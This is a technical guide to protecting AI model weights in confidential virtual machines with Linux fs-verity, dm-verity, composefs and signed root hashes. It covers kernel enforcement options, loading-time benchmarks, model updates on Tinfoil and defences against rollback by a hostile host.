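### Enforcement in the kernel

A check in the loader protects only programs that use that loader. The Linux kernel can enforce rules about fs-verity files in several ways, but most were designed for programs and software packages and fit weights less well.

The Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) applies a system-wide policy to files. It can log a file's hash when a program opens it, or refuse access to a file without a valid signature (appraisal). IMA normally reads a whole file to hash it, but it can use the fs-verity digest instead, which saves a full pass over each shard. The policy must cover files that programs open for reading, not only those they execute.

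IMA's log only records what the machine opened, so a remote client has to get the log, check it against an attested register and know which digests to expect. IMA appraisal blocks unsigned files, but the signature covers a file's contents, not its name. If the owner signed the old and new versions of the model with the same key, IMA would accept a mixture of their shards.

Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE) is a kernel security module whose policy can list individual fs-verity digests, much like the loader's list. IPE controls operations such as running a program or loading a kernel module, so it can stop an unapproved program from running in the guest. It can't stop vLLM from reading unapproved weights, because vLLM reads them as ordinary data, which IPE doesn't restrict.

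fs-verity also has its own signature feature, built-in signatures. The program that enables fs-verity supplies a signature of the file digest, and the kernel stores it with the tree. Whenever a program opens the file, the kernel checks the signature against certificates in a keyring named `.fs-verity`. With the setting `fs.verity.require_signatures`, the kernel refuses to open any fs-verity file without a valid signature.

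That setting doesn't require files to have fs-verity in the first place. An attacker can replace a signed shard with an ordinary file, and the kernel will open it normally. To prevent this, trusted code has to check each file, and by then it could verify a signature itself with an ordinary cryptographic library. Debian's copy of the documentation recommends great care with built-in signatures and lists further drawbacks:

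- Every key in the keyring can sign every file, so an operator can't trust one key for adapters and another for base models.
- Changing a signature means creating the file again.
- The kernel doesn't support Ed25519, a common modern signature algorithm, or check whether a certificate has expired.
- The signature and certificate formats are complex, and code that reads them has often had vulnerabilities.

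Administrators can also write their own rules in BPF, a system for loading small programs into the kernel. A BPF program can request a file's fs-verity digest. Until August 2026, the kernel silently cut the digest short if the program provided too little space, and a rule that compared only a few bytes would have been much easier to fool. The kernel now returns an error instead, according to the Linux kernel stable tree's *kernel/linux.git/fs/verity, branch v7.2.2* (2026).

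For a model server, the check in the loader is the most direct of these options because it ties each digest to a name and covers ordinary reads.

### composefs

composefs, an open-source tool for Linux, provides the same link between names and digests without changes to the inference server. It separates a folder's structure from its contents. The contents go into an object store, a folder with one fs-verity file for each distinct piece of content. The structure goes into a small EROFS image, which holds the names, folders and permissions. For each large file, the image also records where its contents are in the object store and which fs-verity digest they should have.

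The EROFS image is itself a file with fs-verity enabled. Its digest covers every name and every expected digest in the image, so a single 32-byte value again identifies the whole model.

At startup, composefs compares the image's digest with the expected one and mounts the image. It uses overlayfs, a Linux filesystem that combines several folders into one, to connect the file names with their contents. When vLLM opens a shard by name, overlayfs finds the file in the object store and compares its digest with the one in the image. If the digests differ or the file has no fs-verity, vLLM gets an error. The kernel checks the shard's blocks as vLLM reads them.

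As with dm-verity, the launch measurement has to cover the image's expected digest and the code that mounts the image. The mount options must also require fs-verity for every file, since overlayfs can run with these checks switched off.

Two versions of a model can share the shards that didn't change, because the object store keeps identical contents only once. Each version needs only a small EROFS image of its own, whereas with dm-verity it normally needs a complete volume. An outsider can reproduce the EROFS image's digest only with the same permissions, owners and timestamps.

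### A digest on the kernel command line

In July 2026, a proposal for the Linux kernel applied a similar idea to the operating system. Some machines keep their root filesystem in one image file on another filesystem. They currently need an initrd to check the image's fs-verity digest before mounting it, even if the initrd does nothing else.

Curtin (2026) posted the first version, *[RFC PATCH 2/2] init*, on 18 July. It adds a command-line setting, `rootimageverity=`, that takes a hash algorithm and a digest. The kernel stops the boot if the image has a different digest or no fs-verity. On a confidential virtual machine with a measured command line, the launch measurement would then cover every byte of the root filesystem without an initrd.

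The first version checked the open file, but the kernel could look up its name again when mounting it. Curtin's (2026) revision of 27 July, *[RFC PATCH v2 4/4] init*, has the kernel mount the same open file it checked. The loader in the earlier example avoids the same problem in step 5.

The revised proposal also lists two limits. The digest doesn't cover any extra devices that hold an EROFS image's data, so the kernel refuses to boot if the image uses them. The kernel also has to read the carrier's own records to find the image before it can check anything, so Curtin recommends a carrier that is already trustworthy, such as one protected by dm-verity.

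For a model server, the setting would cover the weights only if they were inside the root image. If they were stored separately, the root image could contain the trusted loader and its list. The proposal is a request for comments, so operators can't assume a standard kernel has the setting.

### Practical limits

Copying a protected file or restoring it from a backup normally produces an unprotected file, because the copy includes the data but not the Merkle tree. An operator has to enable fs-verity again on the new file, which gives the same digest if the contents and settings are the same.

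The enable request also can't accept a prebuilt tree, so if ten servers download a model as files, each has to read and hash the whole model before its first use. Kernel developers originally planned to support prebuilt trees but dropped this to keep the interface simple. Modelwrap's packages, by contrast, include the tree. An operator can avoid the repeated work by copying an entire ext4 disk image with fs-verity already enabled on its files, but loses some of the flexibility of separate files.

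If the host alters a weight file between the download and the hashing, the kernel will compute a different digest and the trusted loader will reject the file.

Direct I/O would bypass the check in the filesystem, so the kernel falls back to buffered reads on fs-verity files. A loader written for direct I/O still works, but its reads fill the page cache.

Owners of private models can combine fs-verity with the file encryption built into ext4 and f2fs. As in Modelwrap's encrypted format, the digest covers the unencrypted data, and the filesystem also encrypts the Merkle tree.

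### Filesystem support

ext4 and f2fs have supported fs-verity since Linux 5.4, and btrfs since 5.15. An administrator must enable the `verity` feature on ext4, either when formatting the disk or later with `tune2fs`. On f2fs, this is possible only when formatting. Older kernels without fs-verity can mount such an ext4 filesystem only as read-only.

XFS, the default filesystem of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, is not yet on this list. Albershteyn (2026) posted the tenth version of a 22-patch series, *[v10,00/22] fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree*, on 20 May. The design stores the Merkle tree after the end of the file, as ext4 does, but leaves out hash blocks that cover only empty stretches. The kernel recreates those blocks when it needs them.

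Kernel maintainers have merged the series in parts. In June, Brauner (2026) included four of the patches in *[GIT PULL 13/16 for v7.2] vfs iomap*, a set of changes for Linux 7.2. These patches contain shared code that XFS needs but don't add XFS support. The log for Linux 7.2.2 lacks several other shared functions that the XFS code calls, so that version can't support fs-verity on XFS. On 11 July, syzbot's *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from an automated kernel tester, still listed XFS support as a patch series under review.

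The *fsverity kernel development tree*, based on a test release of Linux 7.3, now includes the missing shared functions. Changes at that stage usually wait for the next version, so Linux 7.4 is probably the earliest that could support fs-verity on XFS. A later revision of Albershteyn's patches lets older kernels mount an XFS filesystem that contains protected files, but only in read-only mode. Until a released kernel includes the XFS code, an operator who wants fs-verity should put the weights on ext4 or btrfs.

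### When to use files instead of a volume

The kernel developers recommend dm-verity for read-only filesystems and fs-verity for files that must be on a writable one. dm-verity therefore suits a confidential virtual machine that serves one fixed model, and the machine needs no special loader.

dm-verity also protects the filesystem's own records. On a Modelwrap volume, the kernel checks the blocks that describe files and folders before EROFS interprets them. With fs-verity on a disk from the host, ext4 has to interpret these records unchecked, and a bug in its code could give a hostile host a way into the guest. This is a good reason to prefer dm-verity on confidential machines even when several models are involved, provided that the operator knows the models in advance.

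fs-verity is more useful when files come and go separately. A provider might serve hundreds of customers' adapters, each a few hundred megabytes, and receive new ones every hour. Packing them all into one volume would mean rebuilding it for every upload, while a separate volume for each adapter would mean managing hundreds of virtual disks. With fs-verity, the server can download an adapter to its writable disk, enable protection and compare the digest with an approved one before loading it.

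Such a server can still keep its operating system and the base model on dm-verity volumes, with the trusted loader on the operating system's volume. Then only the adapters need fs-verity.

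## What verification costs in storage and loading time

dm-verity takes up a little disk space, adds some minutes of work when an operator packs a model, and slows down loading if the drive delivers data faster than the kernel can hash it. It has no effect on a model that is already in GPU memory.

### Tinfoil's benchmark

Tinfoil packed three models and timed each build. It then read all of each model's files with an empty page cache, so every block came from the drive and was checked. The table adds the size of each hash tree, calculated with the formula given earlier, and the speed of each build.

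| Model | Size | Hash tree | Build time | Build rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 4 MB | 5 s | 0.11 GB/s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 1.4 GB | 4 min 5 s | 0.75 GB/s |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 4.4 GB | 13 min 25 s | 0.69 GB/s |

Tinfoil measured about 0.8% extra storage for every model, which matches the formula. Packing temporarily needs much more space, because Modelwrap keeps the downloaded files in one folder and writes the package to another. For Kimi K2, the two folders take up more than 1.1 terabytes, and an encrypted package adds a third copy.

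Writing and hashing the EROFS image takes most of the build time. An operator builds the package once for each model version and can then copy it to any number of servers, so 13 minutes is rarely a problem. Modelwrap's optional `--verify` setting adds another pass over the finished package.

Loading time matters more than storage, because each new server has to load the model before it can answer requests. Tinfoil found that reading the files took about 80% longer with verification on a fast NVMe drive, which is a solid-state drive with a direct high-speed connection to the processor.

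Tinfoil was measuring its own product, and it doesn't report the processor, number of cores, drive speed, kernel version or number of processes reading at once. It also doesn't say whether the unverified reads used the same EROFS image on the same confidential machine. These omissions make the 80% figure hard to apply to other servers, because a faster drive would raise it and a faster processor would lower it.

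### How reading and hashing add up

A simple model shows why. Let D be the amount of data, S the rate at which storage delivers it, h the rate at which one core hashes, and c the number of cores hashing at the same time. Loading takes D/S without verification. With verification, it takes between

max(D/S, D/(h × c)) and D/S + D/(h × c)

The lower figure applies if reading and hashing overlap completely, and the higher one if they don't overlap at all. The kernel can't hash a block before it arrives, so if a loader waits for each request to finish before sending the next, the drive sits idle while the kernel hashes. If the loader keeps several requests going, the kernel can hash the data from one while the drive delivers another.

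Suppose a server reads Kimi K2's 554 gigabytes from a drive that delivers 5 gigabytes per second. Loading takes 111 seconds without verification and 199 seconds with Tinfoil's 80% overhead. The kernel would be hashing 2.8 gigabytes per second if reading and hashing overlapped completely, or 6.25 gigabytes per second if they didn't overlap at all.

*CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured the Linux kernel's SHA-256 code at 0.98 gigabytes per second on 4-kilobyte blocks in a confidential virtual machine. *ExclaveFL* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) hashed a gigabyte in 687 milliseconds on a different machine, or about 1.5 gigabytes per second. At these speeds, hashing at either rate in the example takes between two and six cores.

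With the same two hashing rates, the model gives these loading times for other drives:

| Storage rate | Unverified | Verified, complete overlap | Verified, no overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 GB/s | 2,770 s | 2,770 s | 2,859 s |
| 1 GB/s | 554 s | 554 s | 643 s |
| 5 GB/s | 111 s | 199 s | 199 s |
| 13.4 GB/s | 41 s | 199 s | 130 s |

On a slow network disk, loading takes about 46 minutes, and hashing adds at most a minute and a half. On a very fast drive, hashing takes up most of the loading time, so an even faster drive would help little or not at all.

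The delay ends when the weights reach GPU memory, because the GPU then reads them from there to generate each token, without using the disk or dm-verity. In the 5-gigabyte example, a server's eight GPUs sit idle for an extra 89 seconds, or about 12 GPU-minutes per start. If the server then runs for a day, the delay is 0.1% of its running time. The delay matters more to an operator who starts servers whenever demand rises, because users may be waiting. Programs that run a model directly from mapped files, or load adapters on request, also incur some of the delay while serving.

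### Independent measurements

Sommer and colleagues built a storage system for confidential virtual machines and measured dm-verity for comparison. They used guests with 64 virtual processors and an NVMe drive that can deliver about 13.5 gibibytes per second. The table shows read rates in gigabytes per second.

| Protection | Ordinary virtual machine | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
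| None | 13.41 | 6.56 |
| AES-XTS encryption | 10.33 | 4.10 |
| AES-XTS encryption with SHA-256 | 5.94 | 4.11 |
| dm-verity | 3.42 | 2.53 |

On the confidential machine, a verified read took 2.6 times as long as an unverified one, an overhead of about 160%, or twice Tinfoil's figure. Kimi K2 would take 219 seconds to read instead of 84. The drive was faster than most, and the guests ran Linux 6.17, which came out before a recent improvement to dm-verity's hashing.

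Even without dm-verity, the confidential machine reads at half the speed of an ordinary one, mainly because the guest has to copy all the data out of the buffer it shares with the host. Moving from an ordinary machine without verification to a confidential one with dm-verity would slow reads by a factor of more than five, but only part of that slowdown comes from dm-verity.

Hashing speed probably did not limit dm-verity in this test. At about 1 gigabyte per second each, 64 processors could hash many times more data than dm-verity delivered. The third configuration in the table also checks the data with SHA-256, and it was faster than dm-verity even though it also had to decrypt the data. dm-verity may have used too few of the processors or spent time waiting for something else.

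Modelwrap's encrypted format requires decrypting each block as well as hashing it. In the same confidential machine, one core decrypted about 6 gigabytes per second with AES-XTS, roughly six times its SHA-256 rate. Decryption should therefore add about a sixth as much processor time as hashing.

Sommer and colleagues also tested the effect of overlap in their own system, which encrypts and decrypts data while the drive is transferring other data. Encryption took more than half the total running time but made the test less than 1% longer. When encryption and data transfer alternated instead of overlapping, the test took 70–76% longer. Their system uses a much faster cipher and its own drive software, so the figures don't apply to dm-verity, but the model predicts a difference of this kind.

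Guo and colleagues' result fits the model less well. They used dm-verity on an Azure network disk limited to 200 megabytes per second. Reading a gigabyte from that disk takes 5 seconds, and hashing it takes 0.7 seconds at their own hashing rate. Verification should therefore have lowered the read rate by at most 12%, but they measured a drop of 62%.

The test compared a dm-verity disk on a confidential machine with an unprotected disk on an ordinary one, so the drop reflects both dm-verity and the confidential machine. Hashing can explain only a small part of it. The disk is also limited to 5,000 requests per second, which may explain another part. At that limit, requests must average at least 40 kilobytes to reach 200 megabytes per second, and dm-verity's reads of the hash tree count toward the limit too. When storage is slow, hashing may add little to loading time, but an operator should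 still test the whole path from disk to loader.

### Two hashes in the time of one

Recent kernels hash data faster on each core. SHA-256 processes a message in 64-byte pieces, and each step needs the result of the one before. A modern core can run several instructions at once, but this dependency often makes it wait when it hashes a single block.

*Optimize dm-verity and fsverity using multibuffer hashing* (Biggers, 2024) proposes hashing two blocks together on the same core. The code alternates between instructions for each block, so the core can work on one while the other is waiting. This suits dm-verity and fs-verity because they hash many blocks of equal length that all start with the same salt.

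The gain depends on the processor. With 4,096-byte blocks, Biggers measured SHA-256 running 98% faster on AMD's Zen 4 and 84% faster on the older Zen 1, but only 20% faster on Intel's Sapphire Rapids and 4% faster on Ice Lake.

The Intel processors gain less because they can't run most of their SHA-256 instructions at the same time. Confidential machines based on AMD's SEV-SNP should therefore benefit more than those based on Intel's TDX. Zen 4 might be able to process four blocks at once, but Biggers stopped at two because more would make the code larger and more complicated.

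Linus Torvalds merged the fs-verity version on 29 September 2025, according to the Linux kernel's log (2025), and Linux 6.18 includes it. The dm-verity version followed in Linux 6.19. Both versions pair only data blocks, because the tree has so few hash blocks that speeding them up would make little difference.

Biggers reported about 35% more throughput with either feature for reads with an empty cache. In the October 2025 dm-verity patch, he wrote that this figure was hard to measure because it "jumps around a lot", and he didn't name the drives or processors. Biggers (2025) gave the same estimate and warning in *fsverity*. He didn't mention a test on a confidential machine in any of these messages.

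A 35% rise in throughput shortens loading by 26%. In the Kimi K2 example, it would cut loading from 199 seconds to about 148, leaving an overhead of 33%. In the model, depending on the overlap, loading would take 111 to 156 seconds if hashing became 98% faster, as on Zen 4, and 166 to 185 seconds if it became 20% faster, as on Sapphire Rapids. Tinfoil planned to adopt the improvement after its benchmark, so the 80% overhead evidently comes from an older kernel.

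An earlier change by Biggers made dm-verity save the SHA-256 state after hashing the salt and use simpler calls to the hashing code. In the June 2024 patch, he measured about 15% faster block hashing on x86 processors and 5% on Arm. Version 0 of dm-verity's format doesn't benefit, because it puts the salt after the data.

### Fetching hash blocks earlier

fs-verity also used to lose time waiting for its hash tree. When a program read part of a file, the kernel waited for the data to arrive and only then looked for the hash blocks. If they weren't in memory, it had to go back to the disk before it could check anything.

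*fsverity cleanups, speedup and memory usage optimization v2* (Hellwig, 2026) changed the kernel to request fs-verity's hash blocks at the same time as the data, as dm-verity already did. Torvalds merged the change on 12 February 2026, during the development of Linux 7.0 (Linux kernel, *kernel/linux.git/fs/verity, branch v7.2-rc2*, 2026).

Hellwig reported "huge benefits" for reading files in order but gave no figures. He had tested only with `dd`, a basic copying program, because he couldn't get the benchmark program fio to run on his test file. He expected random reads to gain even more. Weight loaders mostly read in order, so his tests resemble a model load, but they don't show how many seconds a load would save.

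### What an operator can adjust

Reading in parallel is likely to help most. When Sommer and colleagues tested an ordinary ext4 filesystem on a confidential machine, one thread reading large files reached only 30% of the drive's speed. Eight threads reading 1-megabyte files reached 11.2 gibibytes per second, more than 80% of the drive's speed. The tests didn't use dm-verity, where parallel requests also spread the hashing over more cores.

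Request size also affects loading time. Very small requests add overhead and can reach a network disk's limit on requests per second, while very large ones may leave some cores idle. A sensible starting point for tests is to read several weight files at once in requests of about a megabyte. The guest also needs enough processors. Tinfoil's example configuration for Gemma 4 31B has 16, which could hash about 16 gigabytes per second if the kernel kept them all busy.

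The kernel's `prefetch_cluster` setting controls how much of the hash tree dm-verity fetches at a time. According to a comment in Patocka's code, it should be set when the data and the tree share a disk that handles scattered reads badly. Modelwrap keeps both on one disk, so the setting may help on hard drives and some network volumes. It probably helps little on an NVMe drive, which handles scattered reads well.

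Changing the block size is less promising. On x86 processors, 4,096 bytes is already the largest data block that dm-verity accepts, because a block can't be larger than a page of memory. Blocks of 1,024 bytes would need four times as many digests, so Kimi K2's tree would grow from 4.4 to about 17 gigabytes. Hashing would also take about 5% more work, since SHA-256 adds padding to every block.

Removing Modelwrap's 32-byte salt would save almost no hashing time. With padding, SHA-256 has to process 65 pieces of 64 bytes for each 4,096-byte block, with or without the salt. A 64-byte salt adds no work per block either, because the kernel processes it only once and reuses the result. Biggers expected a 64-byte salt to be only marginally faster than a 32-byte one.

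The hash function matters much more. SHA3-256, a newer standard, ran at 0.13 gigabytes per second in Sommer and colleagues' confidential machine, less than a seventh of SHA-256's speed. The interleaved code also works only with SHA-256. Tinfoil fixes the hash function, both block sizes and the salt length in Modelwrap's format, so an operator who changes any of them gets a root hash that standard Modelwrap tools can't reproduce.

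Caching helps only if the same guest reads the weights again, for example after vLLM restarts. Restarting the whole guest empties the cache. In Tinfoil's example, the guest has about 69 gigabytes of memory for a 62.6-gigabyte model, and the kernel and vLLM need some of that memory too, so the guest may lose part of the cache and have to read those blocks again. The verify-once option would skip the repeated hashing, but it isn't safe against a hostile host.

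For a model of that size, there may be little to gain anyway. From a drive that delivers 5 gigabytes per second, Gemma would take about 13 seconds to read without verification and 23 with Tinfoil's overhead. In the same example, vLLM has up to 30 minutes to start before failed health checks count. That is a generous limit, not a measured starting time, but loading the weights is only one part of starting a server.

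When many servers start at once, the effect of verification on loading time depends on which resources they share. If ten servers each load Kimi K2 from a network store that delivers 10 gigabytes per second in total, each receives 1 gigabyte per second and needs at least 554 seconds to load the model. Each server hashes its own copy on its own processor, so verification adds between 0 and 89 seconds, as in the table above. Copying the packages to local drives in advance would shorten the load considerably, but hashing would then take up a larger share of it.

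Ten guests on one physical machine may share the drive and the processor. Hashing one copy of Kimi K2 takes 554 core-seconds at 1 gigabyte per second per core, so hashing ten copies takes about 92 core-minutes. The guests can't share the result because each has to check the data in its own protected memory. An operator can start a few guests at a time so that the first ones are ready sooner.

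## Replacing a model: new root hashes, signatures and rollback

Any change to a model's files, even a one-line fix to `tokenizer.json`, gives its volume a new root hash. An operator therefore can't update a volume in place and has to build a second volume, then start a machine whose measured configuration contains the new root hash.

### An update on Tinfoil

Suppose Google publishes a new revision of Gemma 4 31B. Tinfoil's guide to model weights gives the operator five steps:

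1. Prepare the new commit in the dashboard or with `tinfoil model update`, which takes the latest commit unless the operator names one.
2. Replace the `repo` and `mpk` values in `tinfoil-config.yml`.
3. Publish a new release of the configuration.
4. Deploy that release.
5. Delete the old volume.

Step 2 often involves a third edit, because the model path in vLLM's start command also contains the root hash. If the operator forgets this edit, vLLM looks for a folder that no longer exists and fails to start. Listing the model by name in the container's settings avoids the edit, since the path then contains only the name.

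Tinfoil blocks deletion of a volume while any machine's configuration on the same host refers to it. Deleting Gemma's old volume frees about 63 gigabytes. An operator who might roll back should wait before deleting it, because packing it again would require files that the publisher may have removed.

For a new build, Tinfoil downloads only the files that changed between the two commits, so a tokenizer fix doesn't require downloading 62.6 gigabytes again. Modelwrap still has to write the whole EROFS image and compute a new hash tree. The salt depends on the commit, so every block gets a new digest, including blocks of weights that haven't changed. For Gemma, that takes about 15.4 million hashes, whereas changing a single block with a constant salt would take only five.

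### What the new root hash changes elsewhere

The new root hash changes the configuration file, which changes the kernel command line and therefore the launch measurement. Tinfoil's *Updating* describes two automated stages of publishing a release. The first creates the tag, and the second calculates, signs and publishes the expected measurements. Running machines stay on the old version until the operator deploys the new one.

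Clients then need the new measurement. By default, Tinfoil marks a release as the repository's latest once it is serving production traffic. Clients that look up the latest release get the new measurement from it. A client that has stored a particular tag or measurement rejects the new machine until someone updates the stored value. This is inconvenient, but it prevents an operator from moving the client to another model without the client's approval.

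If the weights are encrypted, their owner has to approve the new release too. Tinfoil's *Private secrets* describes a beta feature in which the owner runs a keyserver holding secrets such as model keys. The keyserver's policy lists the exact repository, release tag and domain of each approved deployment. At every boot, the machine requests a single-use number from the keyserver and includes it in a new attestation. The keyserver releases the secrets only if the attestation is valid and matches an entry in the policy.

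The owner must add an entry for the new tag and restart the keyserver before the operator deploys the release, or the new machine won't start. The master key can stay the same, because Modelwrap derives a different volume key from each root hash.

The Confidential Containers project splits this decision between two policies in Trustee, its key-release service. According to Trustee's *Policies* documentation, an attestation policy compares the machine's measurements with reference values, and a resource policy controls which secrets a workload gets. A model update that changes only the launch measurement would need new reference values but could leave the resource policy unchanged.

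### Running two versions at once

To update a machine that uses one GPU, Tinfoil boots the new version next to the old one and switches traffic when the new version is healthy. If the new version fails its health checks, the old one keeps running. An operator can also hold the new version for review and switch later. This requires a second free GPU on the same host, and Tinfoil refuses the update if there isn't one.

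An eight-GPU machine uses every GPU on its host, so the old version has to stop before the new one can start. Users can't reach the model until the new machine has booted and loaded the weights. In the earlier example, reading the files alone would take more than three minutes for Kimi K2. If the new version fails, the operator has to deploy again, with nothing running in the meantime. An operator with a second host could avoid the gap by starting the new version there and then moving the traffic to it.

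While both versions are running, two measurements are valid. A client that accepts only one will reject some of the machines, so the operator should distribute the new value before the rollout and withdraw the old one afterwards. A single connection can't mix the two versions, because each machine has its own connection key and attestation report.

According to Tinfoil's *Attestation architecture*, the router in Tinfoil's shared inference service accepts only the latest release of each model and repeats this check periodically. If Tinfoil marked a release as the latest when only one of ten machines was running it, the router would stop using the other nine at its next check.

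An operator can rebuild less by putting a base model and an adapter in separate volumes, each with its own entry in the `models` list and its own root hash. Packing a new adapter of a few hundred megabytes then takes seconds and leaves the base model's volume untouched. The configuration file still changes, so the operator needs a new release and a new machine, which has to load the base model again. Every container can read every listed model by default, but an operator can restrict each container to the models it needs.

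### Signing root hashes

A machine can avoid these restarts if its measured software trusts a public key instead of a particular root hash. It then accepts any volume whose root hash has a valid signature from the key's owner, and the root hash and signature can arrive after boot.

The signer signs the root hash, written as 64 hexadecimal characters, and supplies the signature with the volume. In the guest, veritysetup passes the signature to the kernel when it opens the volume. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel checks the signature against its built-in keyring, a set of trusted public keys. It can also be configured to use a secondary keyring, which accepts new keys at run time if a key already in it has signed them. If the check fails, the kernel doesn't create the volume. If it succeeds, the kernel checks every later read against the root hash without rechecking the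 signature.

The Linux kernel documentation for the original change says that signature checking was meant for cases such as volumes mounted after boot, whose root hash the boot process hasn't secured. By default, the kernel still opens unsigned volumes. The `require_signatures` setting makes it reject them, and a client can confirm that the setting is on if the measurement covers the kernel command line.

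The signature covers only the root hash, so the guest still has to get the volume's size from a trusted source. The signer can provide it by signing a small file that contains the root hash, size and salt, which measured code checks before it opens the volume.

Keys in the built-in keyring are also trusted for other things, such as approving kernel security policies, and a model publisher shouldn't have that power. In January 2026, Christian Brauner added a keyring named `.dm-verity`, whose keys are trusted only for approving dm-verity volumes. It is normally empty and sealed. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the setting `dm_verity.keyring_unsealed=1` leaves it open so that a program can add keys during boot. The kernel uses the keyring only after the program has restricted it, and only for signatures it couldn't verify with the other keyrings. On a confidential machine, measured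 code must choose the keys, or the host could add its own.

The new keyring can't limit a key to one model. The Linux kernel's test script *test-dm-verity-keyring.sh* adds keys for three vendors, signs the same root hash with each key in turn and checks that the kernel accepts all three signatures. It also checks that the kernel rejects a signature from an unknown key, a damaged signature and a signature of a different root hash. If an operator trusts a vendor only for adapters, that vendor could still sign a replacement for the base model unless other code checks which key signed which volume.

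### What a signature tells the client

With a fixed signer, an operator can change models without changing the launch measurement. Clients keep the same reference value, and a keyserver that checks only the software needs no new entry. This suits an operator who changes models often and mainly wants to stop the host from substituting weights.

The client learns less, because the attestation report shows only that the machine opens volumes from an approved signer. If the signer has approved both Gemma and a quantized copy of it, the operator can serve either without changing the report. To identify the model, the client also needs a trustworthy record of the root hash.

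systemd, the software that starts and manages services on most Linux systems, can make such a record. Before it opens a dm-verity volume, it adds the root hash and information about the signing keys to a TPM register named `verity`. Lennart Poettering, a systemd developer who posts as pid_eins (2026), announced this in February as a feature of the upcoming version 260. TPMs have few ordinary registers, so systemd creates additional ones in the TPM's storage. If space runs out, it skips the least important ones, so a client should treat a missing `verity` register as a failed check.

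The kernel can also use IMA to log a volume's settings when a program loads them and to add another entry when a program removes the volume, according to *dm-ima* in the Linux kernel documentation. A client can then see that the old model is gone, which a list of opened root hashes wouldn't show. IMA normally leaves out duplicate entries, so if an operator switched from version 1 to version 2 and back, the log might not show the return to version 1. Building the kernel with `CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE` prevents this.

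A client that wants one particular model needs to know its root hash, with or without signatures. Signing and recording let the client approve the software once and each new model separately, but the client has to check the log and request a new report after each change of model.

### Rollback

A signature on an old root hash remains valid after the owner releases a new version. If the owner replaces version 1 of a model because it gives dangerous answers to certain prompts, a host that kept the old volume and its signature can still supply both at the next boot. The signature is genuine and every block matches the root hash, so the kernel opens the old volume.

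A root hash in the measured configuration prevents the host from swapping only the volume, but the host can still boot the entire old release. The attestation report will be genuine and match measurements Tinfoil once signed and published, so only a client or keyserver configured to refuse the old release can reject it. Tinfoil warns that a client that specifies only a repository isn't pinned to its latest release, and recommends adding the tag when a client needs a particular release.

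Operators sometimes need to deliberately roll back to an earlier version, for example when a new one is broken. On Tinfoil, they deploy an older tag, which restores the old configuration and root hash but not the old values of secrets or other saved settings. A rollback by an attacking host can produce the same machine as a rollback by the operator, so any defence against rollback depends on who decides which versions are acceptable.

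| Remedy | How it stops an old model | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | The client or keyserver accepts only the root hashes or releases on its list | A trusted way to update the list with every new version |
| Version floor | The verifier rejects version numbers below a minimum | A signed version number, and a minimum that the host can't reset |
| Revocation | The verifier rejects root hashes or keys that the owner has withdrawn | A way to notice if the host withholds the newest list |
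| Short-lived approvals | The old approval expires and the owner doesn't renew it | Regular renewals, and a trustworthy clock or a new random number for each check |

For a public model, exact hashes are usually the simplest choice, because the client needs the root hash anyway to identify the weights.

A version floor takes more work. dm-verity's signatures contain no version number, so the signer has to add one in a separate signed record. The guest also can't safely store the minimum version on an ordinary disk. Tinfoil's machines keep data between boots only on optional encrypted volumes, and Tinfoil says these have no protection against someone restoring an older copy, so a host could restore an older minimum. A client or keyserver outside the host's control is a better place to store it. Tinfoil's router works somewhat like a version floor because it accepts only the latest release,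 but anyone who can mark an older release as the latest can make the router accept it.

Linux has a form of revocation in IPE. According to *Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE)* in the Linux kernel documentation, a policy can allow all signed dm-verity volumes except those with particular root hashes, and the kernel refuses to replace the policy with an older version. IPE doesn't restrict ordinary reads, so the measured code that opens the volume would have to check the list of excluded root hashes itself.

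For encrypted models, the owner can remove the old release from the keyserver's policy. Machines already running that release keep their keys, but a machine that boots it later gets none. Tinfoil recommends keeping old approvals for as long as those releases may need to boot, including for rollback. An owner who withdraws a dangerous model has to give up rolling back to it. This method doesn't work for public models, which anyone can read without a key.

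Expiry doesn't stop a running machine either, because the kernel checks a signature only when it creates the volume. Someone has to restart the machine, or clients have to check for a current approval before they send prompts. Tinfoil's keyserver decides again at every boot, but no new machine can start while it is unreachable.

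## What the guarantee leaves out, and how the alternatives compare

A valid attestation report that leads to a root hash supports a narrow statement. Whenever the guest kernel returns a block from the protected volume, the block is the one that the builder hashed into that root hash, and otherwise the read fails. This holds under three conditions:

- The processor protects the guest's memory, and nobody else can sign reports in its name.
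- The measured software opens the volume with the attested root hash, the right size and safe options, and nobody takes control of the kernel afterwards.
- Nobody can construct two different blocks with the same SHA-256 hash.

According to the Linux kernel documentation, fs-verity by itself detects only accidental damage. The same is true of dm-verity unless the expected hash comes from the report.

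The statement covers the bytes on a disk, but most clients want to know which model produced their answers. A machine could mount Gemma's volume, verify every read from it and still answer requests with a smaller model from somewhere else. To conclude that Gemma produced a particular answer, a client also has to know that the server loaded its weights only from this volume and didn't change them afterwards, and that the answer came from this machine.

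### Which weights the server loads

Mounting a volume doesn't ensure that the server uses it. Tinfoil tells operators to point the server's start command at the mounted folder, and a client can check both that command and the container image's digest in the measured configuration file.

The client must still trust the code inside the image. A modified vLLM could ignore the path it is given and download other weights over the network, or it could load an adapter on top of the verified ones. A client can rule this out if the image's digest belongs to an official vLLM release, or if someone has inspected the image. dm-verity makes that easier because, as Tinfoil points out, it works with the upstream program, so there are no patches to review.

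### What happens to the weights afterwards

The root hash rules out a quantized copy of the weights on the volume, but vLLM can still quantize them while loading, by rounding them to fewer bits, and every block would pass its check. vLLM can also run with a shorter context window than the model supports. Both are settings in the start command, so a client can see them in the configuration file. Default settings and any quantization built into the program are visible only in the image's code.

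*PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) treats quantization as a step that needs its own evidence. A confidential virtual machine hashes the original model, the quantized model, the settings and the method's name, and the hardware signs the hashes. Quantizing Llama 3.1 8B and producing this evidence took 813 seconds, compared with 774 for quantization alone. A provider could use such evidence to show that a quantized model came from the published one. If the provider then packed the quantized model into a dm-verity volume, the evidence would also have to include that volume's root hash.

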